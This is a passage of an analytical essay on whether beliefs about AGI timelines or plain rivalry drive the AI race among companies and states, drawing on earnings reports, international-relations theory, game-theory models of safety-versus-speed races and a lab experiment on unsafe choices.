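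Investors watch growth. Before Anthropic's listing, its chief financial officer met major investors to calm their concerns about slower revenue growth, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. In *‘Cleared for Takeoff’ in AI*, Parekh (2026) expected OpenAI to list in early 2027, and it will probably face similar concerns.

But investors do not simply reward whoever spends most. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its October results, and that Amazon's shares fell by about 7%. Both had disappointed analysts on revenue and earnings while spending heavily on AI. Microsoft's shares rose by about 4% after it beat expectations, even though it had spent less than analysts predicted. These reactions look like pressure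 for growth and profit, which can restrain a race as well as drive it.

It is harder to say whether investors' role in the race depends on a belief in short timelines. Investors would compare companies in any industry. But Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and investors would not pay that much for present sales alone. Some shareholders may expect only rapid growth in business software while others expect AGI, and the share price does not show how many hold each view.

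Researchers are scarce too, and companies would compete for them in any fast-growing technical field. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh described this competition in 2018, when few people in power expected AGI soon. A company that slows down risks losing staff who want to work on the best models. But the competition can also favour caution if researchers care about safety. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Dario Amodei asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned those companies down. Companies would bid for scarce researchers anyway, but beliefs about AGI may partly explain how high they bid.

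### Spending, and the reasons executives give

The largest sums come from four companies that made enormous profits before the AI boom. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks what they plan to spend on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment:

| Company | 2026 plan as of January | 2026 plan as of October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
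| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $128 billion in all of 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Google expects to increase its spending significantly in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more".

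Executives mostly justify this by pointing to customer demand. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that customers were "gobbling up" computing capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the Amazon call, adds that the company has to invest if it wants to keep its lead, a reason that is explicitly about rivals. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence and found none for Amazon or Google.

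Jassy also rejects the idea that AI will have one winner. Millward (2026) reports in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two or three years, and most customers to use several. He thinks early leaders never keep the whole market, citing TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI systems, which people expected to dominate until PyTorch overtook it.

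Amazon is spending more than any of the others, while its chief executive, Andy Jassy, denies that the market is winner-take-all. This is good evidence that companies can compete heavily without holding that belief. It is weaker evidence about the race to build the most capable AI, because Amazon is mainly competing to rent out computers and sell access to other companies' models, so it profits whichever lab is ahead. Jassy also has a commercial reason to tell customers that they will need many models, since Amazon sells access to them through its Bedrock service.

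Earnings calls are poor evidence of what executives believe about AGI, because an executive who expected superintelligence in two years might still talk to shareholders about orders and margins. Some executives do mention superintelligence, however. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had made progress towards "personal superintelligence for everyone", according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

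Whatever led the companies to invest, they are now committed to spending heavily. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found in Alphabet's quarterly filing that the company has committed to $924.4 billion of purchases in the coming years. It has another $130.5 billion of leases on data centres and energy that have not yet started. Its customers have contracted for $567.7 billion of revenue that it has not yet earned. The purchases and this revenue are not directly comparable, because some of the purchases, such as video rights, serve other parts of the business. But Alphabet clearly has to find more customers for the capacity it has agreed to buy.

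These fixed investments could keep a race going after the beliefs behind it were gone. Google expects its servers to last about six years, and an idle server earns nothing. A company that had stopped believing in AGI would still want to fill its data centres, and would have to take customers from rivals doing the same. But it would have less reason to add capacity, so fixed investments explain why competition would fade slowly, not why spending should rise each year.

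### States without an enforcer

No authority above the United States and China can hold them to a promise the way a court can hold a company to a contract. Each has to consider what happens if it restrains itself and the other does not. Even a modest lead in cyberattacks, intelligence or weapons would be worth having, so both have a reason to race even if AGI is far off or never arrives.

AI makes an agreement particularly hard to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often work in the same way. To verify limits on military AI, inspectors would need to see economic as well as military secrets. This would be true of systems that help plan logistics or find software flaws, and not only of superintelligence. (Mutual fear can then make defensive steps look threatening,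 which political scientists call the security dilemma.)

A state could also reject the idea of a decisive advantage and keep competing. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume, thinks AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence, because a state could never be sure of destroying all its enemy's weapons. On his account, even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear power. But most governments would still want that advantage.

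American policy since 2025 is the clearest case of a state acting this way. The Trump administration doubted that AGI was near but still raced, treating beating China as more important than regulating AI companies. It expected large benefits from leading in AI, but they were the kind states have sought from industrial leadership for centuries.

China, whose plans focus on adoption rather than AGI, fits this argument less well. A government can want its factories and hospitals to adopt AI quickly for the sake of growth, and its companies to keep up with American ones, but in China neither motive has led to the concentrated national effort that a race to the frontier would involve. China shows that competition can continue without a belief in superintelligence, though it may be much less intense.

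### Is expected profit a belief too?

A company that builds a data centre expects to sell the computing power, and that expectation is a belief about the future. If such beliefs count, the view that rivalry creates the race seems to reduce to the view that beliefs create it.

Defenders can reply that beliefs about superintelligence and beliefs about current profits rest on different evidence. Nobody has yet earned anything from superintelligence, so a good argument or a disappointing year could change a forecast about it. Profits from selling AI and cloud services already appear in company accounts. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier. Google Cloud's rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Jassy would still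 have these customers if a critic persuaded him that superintelligence was fifty years away, so the critic would have to show that they were about to leave to talk him out of competing.

This is a good reply for current sales, but the companies are spending well beyond them. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon's investments exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June to help pay for its AI expansion. Jassy expects Amazon's cloud business to grow from $184 billion in annual revenue to $1 trillion within five to ten years, which would take annual growth of about 18% over ten years or about 40% over five. The faster forecast assumes that AI will take over a great deal of work, though neither mentions superintelligence.

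Some of the revenue also comes from companies that do believe in AGI. Amazon's new cloud agreements in the quarter included OpenAI and Meta. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's listing, reports that the company has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. A cloud company that sells capacity to these labs profits from their beliefs without having to share them, and would lose business if the labs changed their minds. Jassy's remark that well over half of Amazon's AI revenue comes from inference, or running finished models, suggests that much of the demand is for present use, but it does not show how much of that use comes from the labs.

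Ordinary profit is a weaker explanation for why anyone would knowingly take a large risk of catastrophe. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, and that only a prize as large as the world makes this rational. That is probably right about a 50% chance of destroying one's own company, but it is less convincing about dangers that are smaller or fall mostly on other people, since companies in ordinary markets have often sold products they knew to be harmful. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and went ahead with its listing.

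Anthropic's plans give some support to both views. In Mowshowitz's reading, its business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also reads the prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone, despite the calls for a slowdown in 2026, because the company thinks any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. Fear of rivals would give Anthropic a reason not to slow down alone even if it expected gradual progress. But without the belief in recursive self-improvement, it would be much harder to justify committing $800 billion to computing.

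## The case that beliefs and racing cause each other

Anthropic's plans rest on a belief in recursive self-improvement and a fear of rivals, and each may strengthen the other. A company that expects a breakthrough builds more data centres. A rival sees them, decides something important must be coming and builds its own, which the first company takes as a sign that it was right. After a few rounds, each company's belief depends partly on the other's spending, so it makes little sense to treat either the belief or the race as the sole cause of the other.

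On this third view, beliefs make companies and states race, and racing also strengthens those beliefs. This can happen in at least four ways.

### A rival's spending as evidence

Executives seldom know what a rival has discovered, but they can see roughly what it spends, and in AI the sums are large. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings at 2.5% of national output in the third quarter of 2026, about double its average from 2009 to 2024.

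*Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) shows why it can be rational to treat a rival's spending as evidence. In its model, two companies look for the same invention, and only the first to find it gets anything. Neither knows how soon the invention is likely to arrive, so they are in effect unsure about the timeline. Each starts with a private hint about it, then sees only whether the other is still in the race. If B is still paying for research, A can infer that B's hint was good enough to justify staying, so A becomes more optimistic, and B draws the same inference about A.

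When B gives up, A learns how weak B's hint was. A may then quit at once and regret not having left earlier, which Moscarini and Squintani call the survivor's curse. Two rivals can therefore sustain each other's belief and then both lose it at nearly the same time. The paper mentions the "fifth-generation" computer projects of the 1980s, in which teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe tried to build massively parallel machines. All gave up in the early 1990s, after the few machines they produced failed commercially. That fits the model, but the teams would also have left together if they had simply reacted to the same sales figures.

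The companies in the model know exactly how much a rival's presence reveals, but real executives may not. If four labs each spend heavily because the other three do, a fifth lab that treats their spending as four independent opinions will be far too confident.

### Faster progress

Racing can also make a prediction of short timelines come true. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person needs to do the task. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months, while the computing power used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. In their model the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would stretch the doubling time to fourteen months.

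They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Agents would first reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend implies. These forecasts date from November 2025, and the size of the delays matters more than the exact years. If companies are buying much of the extra computing power because of rivalry, that rivalry could be bringing AGI years closer.

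The model assumes that computing power limits progress, rather than researchers or ideas. It therefore leaves out the possibility that AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that more chips hardly matter. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be under way, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering work in AI. If so, spending on chips might affect timelines less, though a race could still bring rapid self-improvement sooner.

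If racing has shortened the timeline to AGI, leaders who believe in the shorter timeline are right, and nobody could honestly persuade them otherwise. Someone would have to slow the spending before a longer timeline became correct. Racing does not make the belief in a decisive advantage true in the same way. If several labs reach AGI within months of one another, they may all lack the long lead that such an advantage needs.

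### Companies that profit from the belief

An AI race creates companies that gain when governments believe there is one. According to Transformer, Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the American military, pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Such companies can spend some of their earnings promoting that belief. The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

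Investors and AI executives also use the same message to oppose regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI later launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China. If such campaigns succeed, companies can move faster. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. If he is right, competition among those companies is one reason that money is going into warnings about China.

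Officials depend on AI companies for much of what they know about the technology. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry to earlier interest groups that had privileged information and that exaggerated foreign threats.

But policymakers do not always believe what AI companies tell them. Days before the inauguration, Sam Altman told Trump by phone that the industry would achieve AGI during his presidency (The Japan Times, 2025), but several of Trump's advisers continued to dismiss the idea that AGI was imminent. Companies also lobby for different policies. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, called export controls "misguided". The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but it might have grown without any lobbying, because AI improved a great deal in those years.

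### Secrecy

Competitors have good reason to hide what they know. Moscarini and Squintani cite a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories, which found that companies typically protected the profits from their inventions through secrecy and by being early. Governments also have security reasons. China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report that Amadori and colleagues cite. This may prevent leaks, but it also leaves Americans with fewer people to ask about China's plans.

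Even without secrecy, AI is hard to judge from outside. Rendall and colleagues point out that it can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A cautious planner will then assume that the rival is further ahead, or more determined, than the evidence shows. Missing information can also make a state overconfident, and Rendall and colleagues worry that two states might go to war because each expected to win. Either mistake could feed a race. By their account, however, AI development is not yet as secretive as the nuclear arms race was, so the effect of secrecy may still be modest.

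### The security dilemma and the spiral model

Political scientists described a similar loop long before AI. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains why the security dilemma is worse between states than between neighbours. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But when Britain kept a navy large enough to protect its shipping, the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, which made those countries less safe.

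The dilemma can turn into a spiral when each side misreads the other's response. Suppose A arms only to defend itself and assumes that B knows this. If B then arms too, A concludes that B is hostile, because A thinks B had nothing to fear. A arms further, and B reasons the same way about A. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes this spiral model as an account of how competition can grow between states that want only security.

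Jervis's example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of guilt.

The self-fulfilling race that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of would be a spiral of this kind, and American chip policy may have started one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the October 2022 export controls as the defensive part of a policy that also helped American companies pursue AGI. Beijing could see both parts as an attempt to keep China down. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect" between American controls and Chinese responses, and expects China to look for leverage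 elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

Public statements can alarm a rival too. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

That was one remark at one meeting, and China has not responded with the centralised AGI project that a full spiral might produce. The evidence that American fears led to American restrictions is stronger than the evidence that those restrictions made China race.

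Some rivals are driven by more than fear. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War began. If one side wants to dominate, the other side's fear is accurate and reassurance will not end the race.

### How feedback can strengthen a correction

Suppose that belief and race intensity each have a score. Every extra point of belief adds 0.6 points of intensity, and every extra point of intensity adds 0.6 points of belief. These figures are only an illustration. Now a convincing report lowers belief by 10 points. Without feedback, intensity would fall by 6 points and stay there. With feedback, the lower intensity weakens belief further, which lowers intensity again:

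| Round | Further fall in belief | Further fall in intensity | Total fall in intensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 2.16 | 8.16 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.78 | 8.94 |
| All later rounds | 0.73 | 0.44 | 9.38 |

The total is 6 ÷ (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or about 9.4 points, so the feedback increases the report's effect by more than half. If both effects were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the same report would lower intensity by about 47 points. If they were 1 or more, any small push would keep growing until something else stopped it, such as a shortage of money.

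Feedback strengthens a false alarm just as much as a correction. It also means governments could start by slowing the race instead of changing beliefs. A treaty that directly cut the race's intensity by 10 points would end up lowering belief by about 9.4 points, even if nobody argued about timelines.

### When a small correction changes nothing

In that example, every small change in belief changes conduct a little. But some decisions, such as whether to start a crash programme, are closer to all or nothing. Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt, which is a trust dilemma. If all the hunters cooperate, they catch a stag and eat well, but each will chase a rabbit instead if he expects another to do so. A hunter who voices his doubts makes the others more likely to leave, which makes his doubts more reasonable.

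Katzke and Futerman's payoffs for the trust dilemma show where the threshold lies. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A state that expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage might rate holding back alone much lower. The table adds two invented values for that fear:

| Payoff from holding back alone | A state races if it puts the chance of its rival racing above | A state that puts that chance at 80% |
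| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 42% | Races |
| −5 | 57% | Races |
| 0 | 89% | Holds back |

Suppose two states both start in the top row, and each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will race, so both race. If a report halves their fear of being left behind, they move to the middle row but keep racing. If a more persuasive report moves them to the bottom row, both stop. Once each has seen the other hold back, its estimate might fall from 80% to 10%. Even if the original fear then returned in full, neither would start racing again, because 10% is well below the top row's 42% threshold.

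If only one state changes its mind, it holds back alone, sees its rival racing and probably starts racing again. A state that is certain its rival will race keeps racing in all three rows, so arguments that the prize is smaller will not stop it unless its expectations of the rival also change.

Besides inspection, Jervis suggests dividing a large agreement into small steps to limit what either side can lose at each one. It also helps if planners consider restraint. A British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building and, as Jervis notes, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

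The same correction can therefore have a larger effect than expected, or none. If a government publishes a sober forecast and the race does not change, it cannot conclude that beliefs are unimportant, because the forecast may have fallen just short of the threshold.

### Telling the three views apart

One test is whether beliefs or spending change first. If beliefs cause the race, leaders should change their timelines before they change their spending, and that spending should not change what their rivals believe. If rivalry causes it, spending should follow competitors' moves whatever leaders think about AGI. If beliefs and racing cause each other, changes in belief should come before some changes in spending and after others.

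The order in which beliefs and spending change can mislead, because an impressive new model may change everyone's timelines and budgets at once. Beliefs might then seem to change first only because executives give interviews more often than companies publish accounts. An event that changed only spending would be more informative. Suppose higher interest rates forced several labs to cut back, and executives elsewhere then lengthened their timelines by more than the lost computing power could explain. Those executives had probably been treating the labs' spending as evidence of how soon advanced AI would arrive.

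Another test is whether the race continues after the belief is gone. If beliefs caused the race, it should wind down, but if rivalry caused it, it should continue much as before. If beliefs and racing steadily reinforce each other, the race should slow by more than the direct effect of losing the belief. If that feedback has a threshold, the race may not slow at all until both sides suddenly stop.

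A race held in place by a threshold can thus look exactly like one that never depended on the belief. Observers might be able to tell them apart only after a joint halt with good inspection, which would last without penalties only if a threshold had sustained the race.

This flexibility is a weakness of the third view. It can explain both a race that ends when a belief fails and one that continues. It therefore predicts little until someone specifies in advance how strong the feedback is and where any threshold lies, and for AI both are guesses.

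Feedback also makes it harder to measure how much risk racing adds. If racing in January strengthens beliefs by June, comparing only companies with equal beliefs in June will leave out any effect the racing had through those beliefs.

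## Does rivalry add risk when beliefs stay the same?

Nobody can hold constant what the leaders of two AI companies believe, remove one company and watch whether the other slows down. This is easy in a mathematical model, and laboratory experiments come fairly close to it. A model can show whether rivalry would add risk among people who hold the same beliefs and respond rationally to them, and experiments can test whether real people behave that way.

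### More rivals for the same prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a range starting at zero, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus "enmity" to the other teams. At an enmity of 0, a rival's success is as good for a team as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

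Adding teams isolates the effect of rivalry, because the prize and the danger of a given level of safety stay the same. Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly gains the same extra chance of winning however many rivals it has. But the lower safety can hurt it only if it wins, because only the winner's AI matters. A team with more rivals wins less often, so the same cut in safety does it less harm on average.

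In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Each team's safety then equals the top of the capability range divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. If capability ranges from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team without rivals would take no risk, since skimping on safety would gain it nothing.

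Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With a capability range of 0 to 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

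Enmity reflects both rivalry and how much a team expects to lose by coming second. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extended the model by letting all teams promise part of the winner's profits to good causes. Shrinking the prize in the same proportion for winner and losers doesn't change any team's choice of safety. Narrowing the gap between winning and losing has the same effect as lowering enmity and makes every team more careful. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with two uninformed teams falls from 50% to zero.

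If the teams in the model came to think AI was half as valuable, whoever built it, they would cut as many corners as before. They would become more careful only if they also came to think that second place was less bad, which is close to a belief about whether the market is winner-take-all. Changing the number of teams is therefore the only way to use the model to test rivalry separately from beliefs.

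### Two firms with the same beliefs

The teams in that model choose their safety level once and can't respond to one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that develop a technology over time, each watching whether the other has stopped. The firms have the same information about the profits and the danger, and each knows the other is rational.

Each firm's technology advances at a steady speed until the firm stops, after which it cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall as its rival's improves. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they continue to profit from what they have built.

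A firm should keep developing as long as the percentage increase in its future profits from continuing exceeds the risk of losing them all. If another month of development would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues, and it stops once the monthly risk reaches 3%. The size of the profits doesn't affect this decision, because doubling them doubles both what the firm could gain and what it could lose.

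The percentage gain depends on how close the rival is. A firm that is level with a competitor can win customers by pulling ahead, whereas a firm already far ahead has few left to win. Fudenberg and Koh use two cases to set lower and upper limits on how far the technology can go. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had kept level until then and would advance no further.

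Neither firm goes past the ceiling in any equilibrium. Suppose both have reached it and A stops. B is now level with a rival that will never move again, so B's best choice is to stop too. A can foresee this, so it knows that stopping would end the danger for both firms. Continuing would add more risk than the extra profit is worth, even if B stood still, so A stops.

No equilibrium ends before the floor either. In this model, a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's percentage gain from continuing, so the last firm still developing has at least as strong a reason to continue as it would if its rival were still at the start. The two firms could not both stop before the floor, because each would do better by continuing after the other had stopped.

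In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profit is its share of the market multiplied by a prize that grows with its own technology. If the firms' technology levels are x and y, the first firm's share is

e^(γx) ÷ (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The share sensitivity γ sets how much a lead increases a firm's market share. When γ is 0, each firm gets half the market whatever it does. When γ is 1, a firm one unit ahead gets 73%, and as γ grows further the market approaches winner-take-all.

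In this example, the share sensitivity is 1 and the prize grows at a rate of 0.3. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, so it is 0.2 × e^(0.4t) after t units of development. When the firms are level, further development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.8, with 0.3 coming from the growing prize and 0.5 from winning customers. The hazard reaches 0.8 when t is about 3.47, which is the ceiling. If the rival is stuck at the start, the rate of gain is 0.3 + 1 ÷ (e^t + 1), which falls as the firm pulls ahead. It equals the hazard when t is about 1.91, which is the floor.

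The hazard accumulated by time t is H = 0.5 × (e^(0.4t) − 1), which is 0.57 at the floor and 1.5 at the ceiling. The chance of disaster by then is 1 − e^(−H), or 44% at the floor and 78% at the ceiling.

A monopolist would have no customers to take from rivals, so it would gain only 0.3 by continuing. It would stop at about 1.01, after running a 22% risk. Two firms deciding together would stop at the same point, because any share one gained, the other would lose.

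| Share sensitivity | Market share of a firm one unit ahead | Risk with one firm, or two deciding together | Risk with two rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 22% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 22% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 22% | 45–58% |
| 1 | 73% | 22% | 44–78% |

These percentages follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas but do not appear in their paper. They are not forecasts, because the parameters are only illustrative.

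In the bottom row, the lone firm and the two rivals agree about the profits, the danger and the market. Rivalry alone raises the risk from 22% to at least 44%. It may well raise the risk to 78%, because both firms go to the ceiling in the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for these values. In this model, rivalry is an independent cause of risk.

The top row limits that conclusion, because a rival adds no risk if a lead brings no extra share of the market. A high share sensitivity also adds no risk if there is no rival. Rivalry and the belief that the market rewards a lead have their effect only together, like the drug and the protein in Pearl and Mackenzie's example. But the belief need not be extreme. At a share sensitivity of 0.5, rivalry still at least doubles the risk, even though a firm that is a full unit ahead, roughly the whole distance a lone firm would travel, gets only 62%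 of the market.

Ending the rivalry would still leave the 22% risk that a lone firm accepts. A firm in the model is willing to gamble because a disaster would cost it only its future profits. If the disaster also killed people who had no stake in the firms, the public would want development to stop much earlier.

Some of the model's assumptions probably make rivalry look less dangerous than it is. In the main version, the danger ends when development stops. If it instead persisted at the level already reached, a firm would weigh its gain from continuing against only the loss from the added danger, since the existing danger would remain even if it stopped. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 0.1, that loss never exceeds 0.4. Two evenly matched rivals each gain 0.8 by continuing, so they would never stop. A lone firm would still stop at about 1.01, although disaster would eventually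 come in either case.

The assumption that stopping is permanent is harder to judge. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could stop and later resume, the threat to resume could sustain races beyond the ceiling, but could also make firms stop earlier.

### Slow news and doubtful rivals

The ceiling holds only because each firm can see the other stop and trusts it to behave sensibly. Real companies are less sure of each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

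Fudenberg and Koh study this problem in a simpler example, where the hazard is always greater than the gain from continuing, so each firm would rather stop at once, provided the other does too. The hazard is 1, so a race that nobody stopped would last one unit of time on average before the disaster. A firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with its own technology and shrink at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. The discount rate is 0.1.

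Suppose first that each firm is sure the other is rational, but learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground, and its rival's work still risks disaster. If the average delay is longer than 15 units, neither firm can gain by stopping first, and racing until the disaster is an equilibrium, though so is both firms stopping at once. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so both may keep developing for a while. When the average delay is short enough, the extra development is at most roughly proportional to it.

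A threshold of 15 units is very easy to meet when a race lasts only one unit on average. In this example, even poor monitoring is enough to rule out an endless race between firms that trust each other's judgement.

The effect of monitoring also depends on what it reveals. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take more risks when they learn how capable their rivals are, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms take fewer risks when they learn sooner that a rival has stopped. An inspector might therefore reduce risk by reporting only whether a company has stopped training, and not how good its models are.

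Now suppose each firm also thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop, whatever happens. With an average delay of two units, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three zones of trust:

| Chance each firm gives that its rival is rational | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Below 9% | Every equilibrium is a race until the disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once or race until the disaster |
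| Above 17% | Rational firms can stop at once, and an endless race between them becomes unlikely as trust grows |

If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

In the lowest zone, two rational firms that agree completely about the profits and the danger still end up in a disastrous race, only because each is mistaken about the other. Better grounds for trust would be enough to prevent this, even if their beliefs about timelines and the prize stayed the same.

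The thresholds are low because the danger in the example is so great that racing is nearly worthless, so a firm has little to lose by trusting its rival to be rational. Firms need more trust in each other when the danger is milder. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, they would end up in a ruinous race unless each thought the other had at least a 38% chance of being rational. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma works the same way.

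A partial improvement in monitoring could even remove an agreement to stop that had worked without it, at least between firms that trust each other very little. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the two can still stop together. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they can't, because each prefers to keep going until it has seen the other stop. If it takes less than 0.6 units, a firm does better to stop first and expect a rational rival to follow.

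In this example, a rational firm that thought the hazard was below 0.5 would never want to stop, because the gain from continuing would always look larger than the danger. Its competitor would face the same problem as if the firm ignored danger altogether. Two companies can therefore agree about the prize and the timeline and still fail to restrain each other because one of them thinks the hazard is lower.

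### An experiment in which everyone had a rival

Real people may not reason as these firms do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analysed the choices of 338 people who were recruited online and played companies in a technology race. Each played against one other person for at least five rounds. From then on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

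In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2. If they were level, they split the 100 units.

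Players who chose Unsafe also risked losing everything, but only if they won or tied. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Under these payoffs, a rival gives players a strong reason to take risks. Suppose a race has nine rounds and a maximum risk of 60%, and the opponent plays Safe whatever the player does. If the player were guaranteed the 100 units, playing Safe throughout would earn 109. Playing Unsafe once would add 1.4 units but carry a 6.7% risk of losing everything, so the expected total would fall to about 103. Without that guarantee, playing Safe throughout leads to a tie and earns 59. Playing Unsafe once then wins the race and raises the expected total to about 103. The prize and the risk are the same in both cases, so the change from a loss of about 6 units to a gain of about 44 comes from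 competition.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The experimenters had preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how they played. The experimenters added the 10% group later, after the first results had differed from their model's predictions.

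Participants were also more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, an Unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the odds by about 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.61), so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. This looks like the fear of being left behind that people attribute to AI companies.

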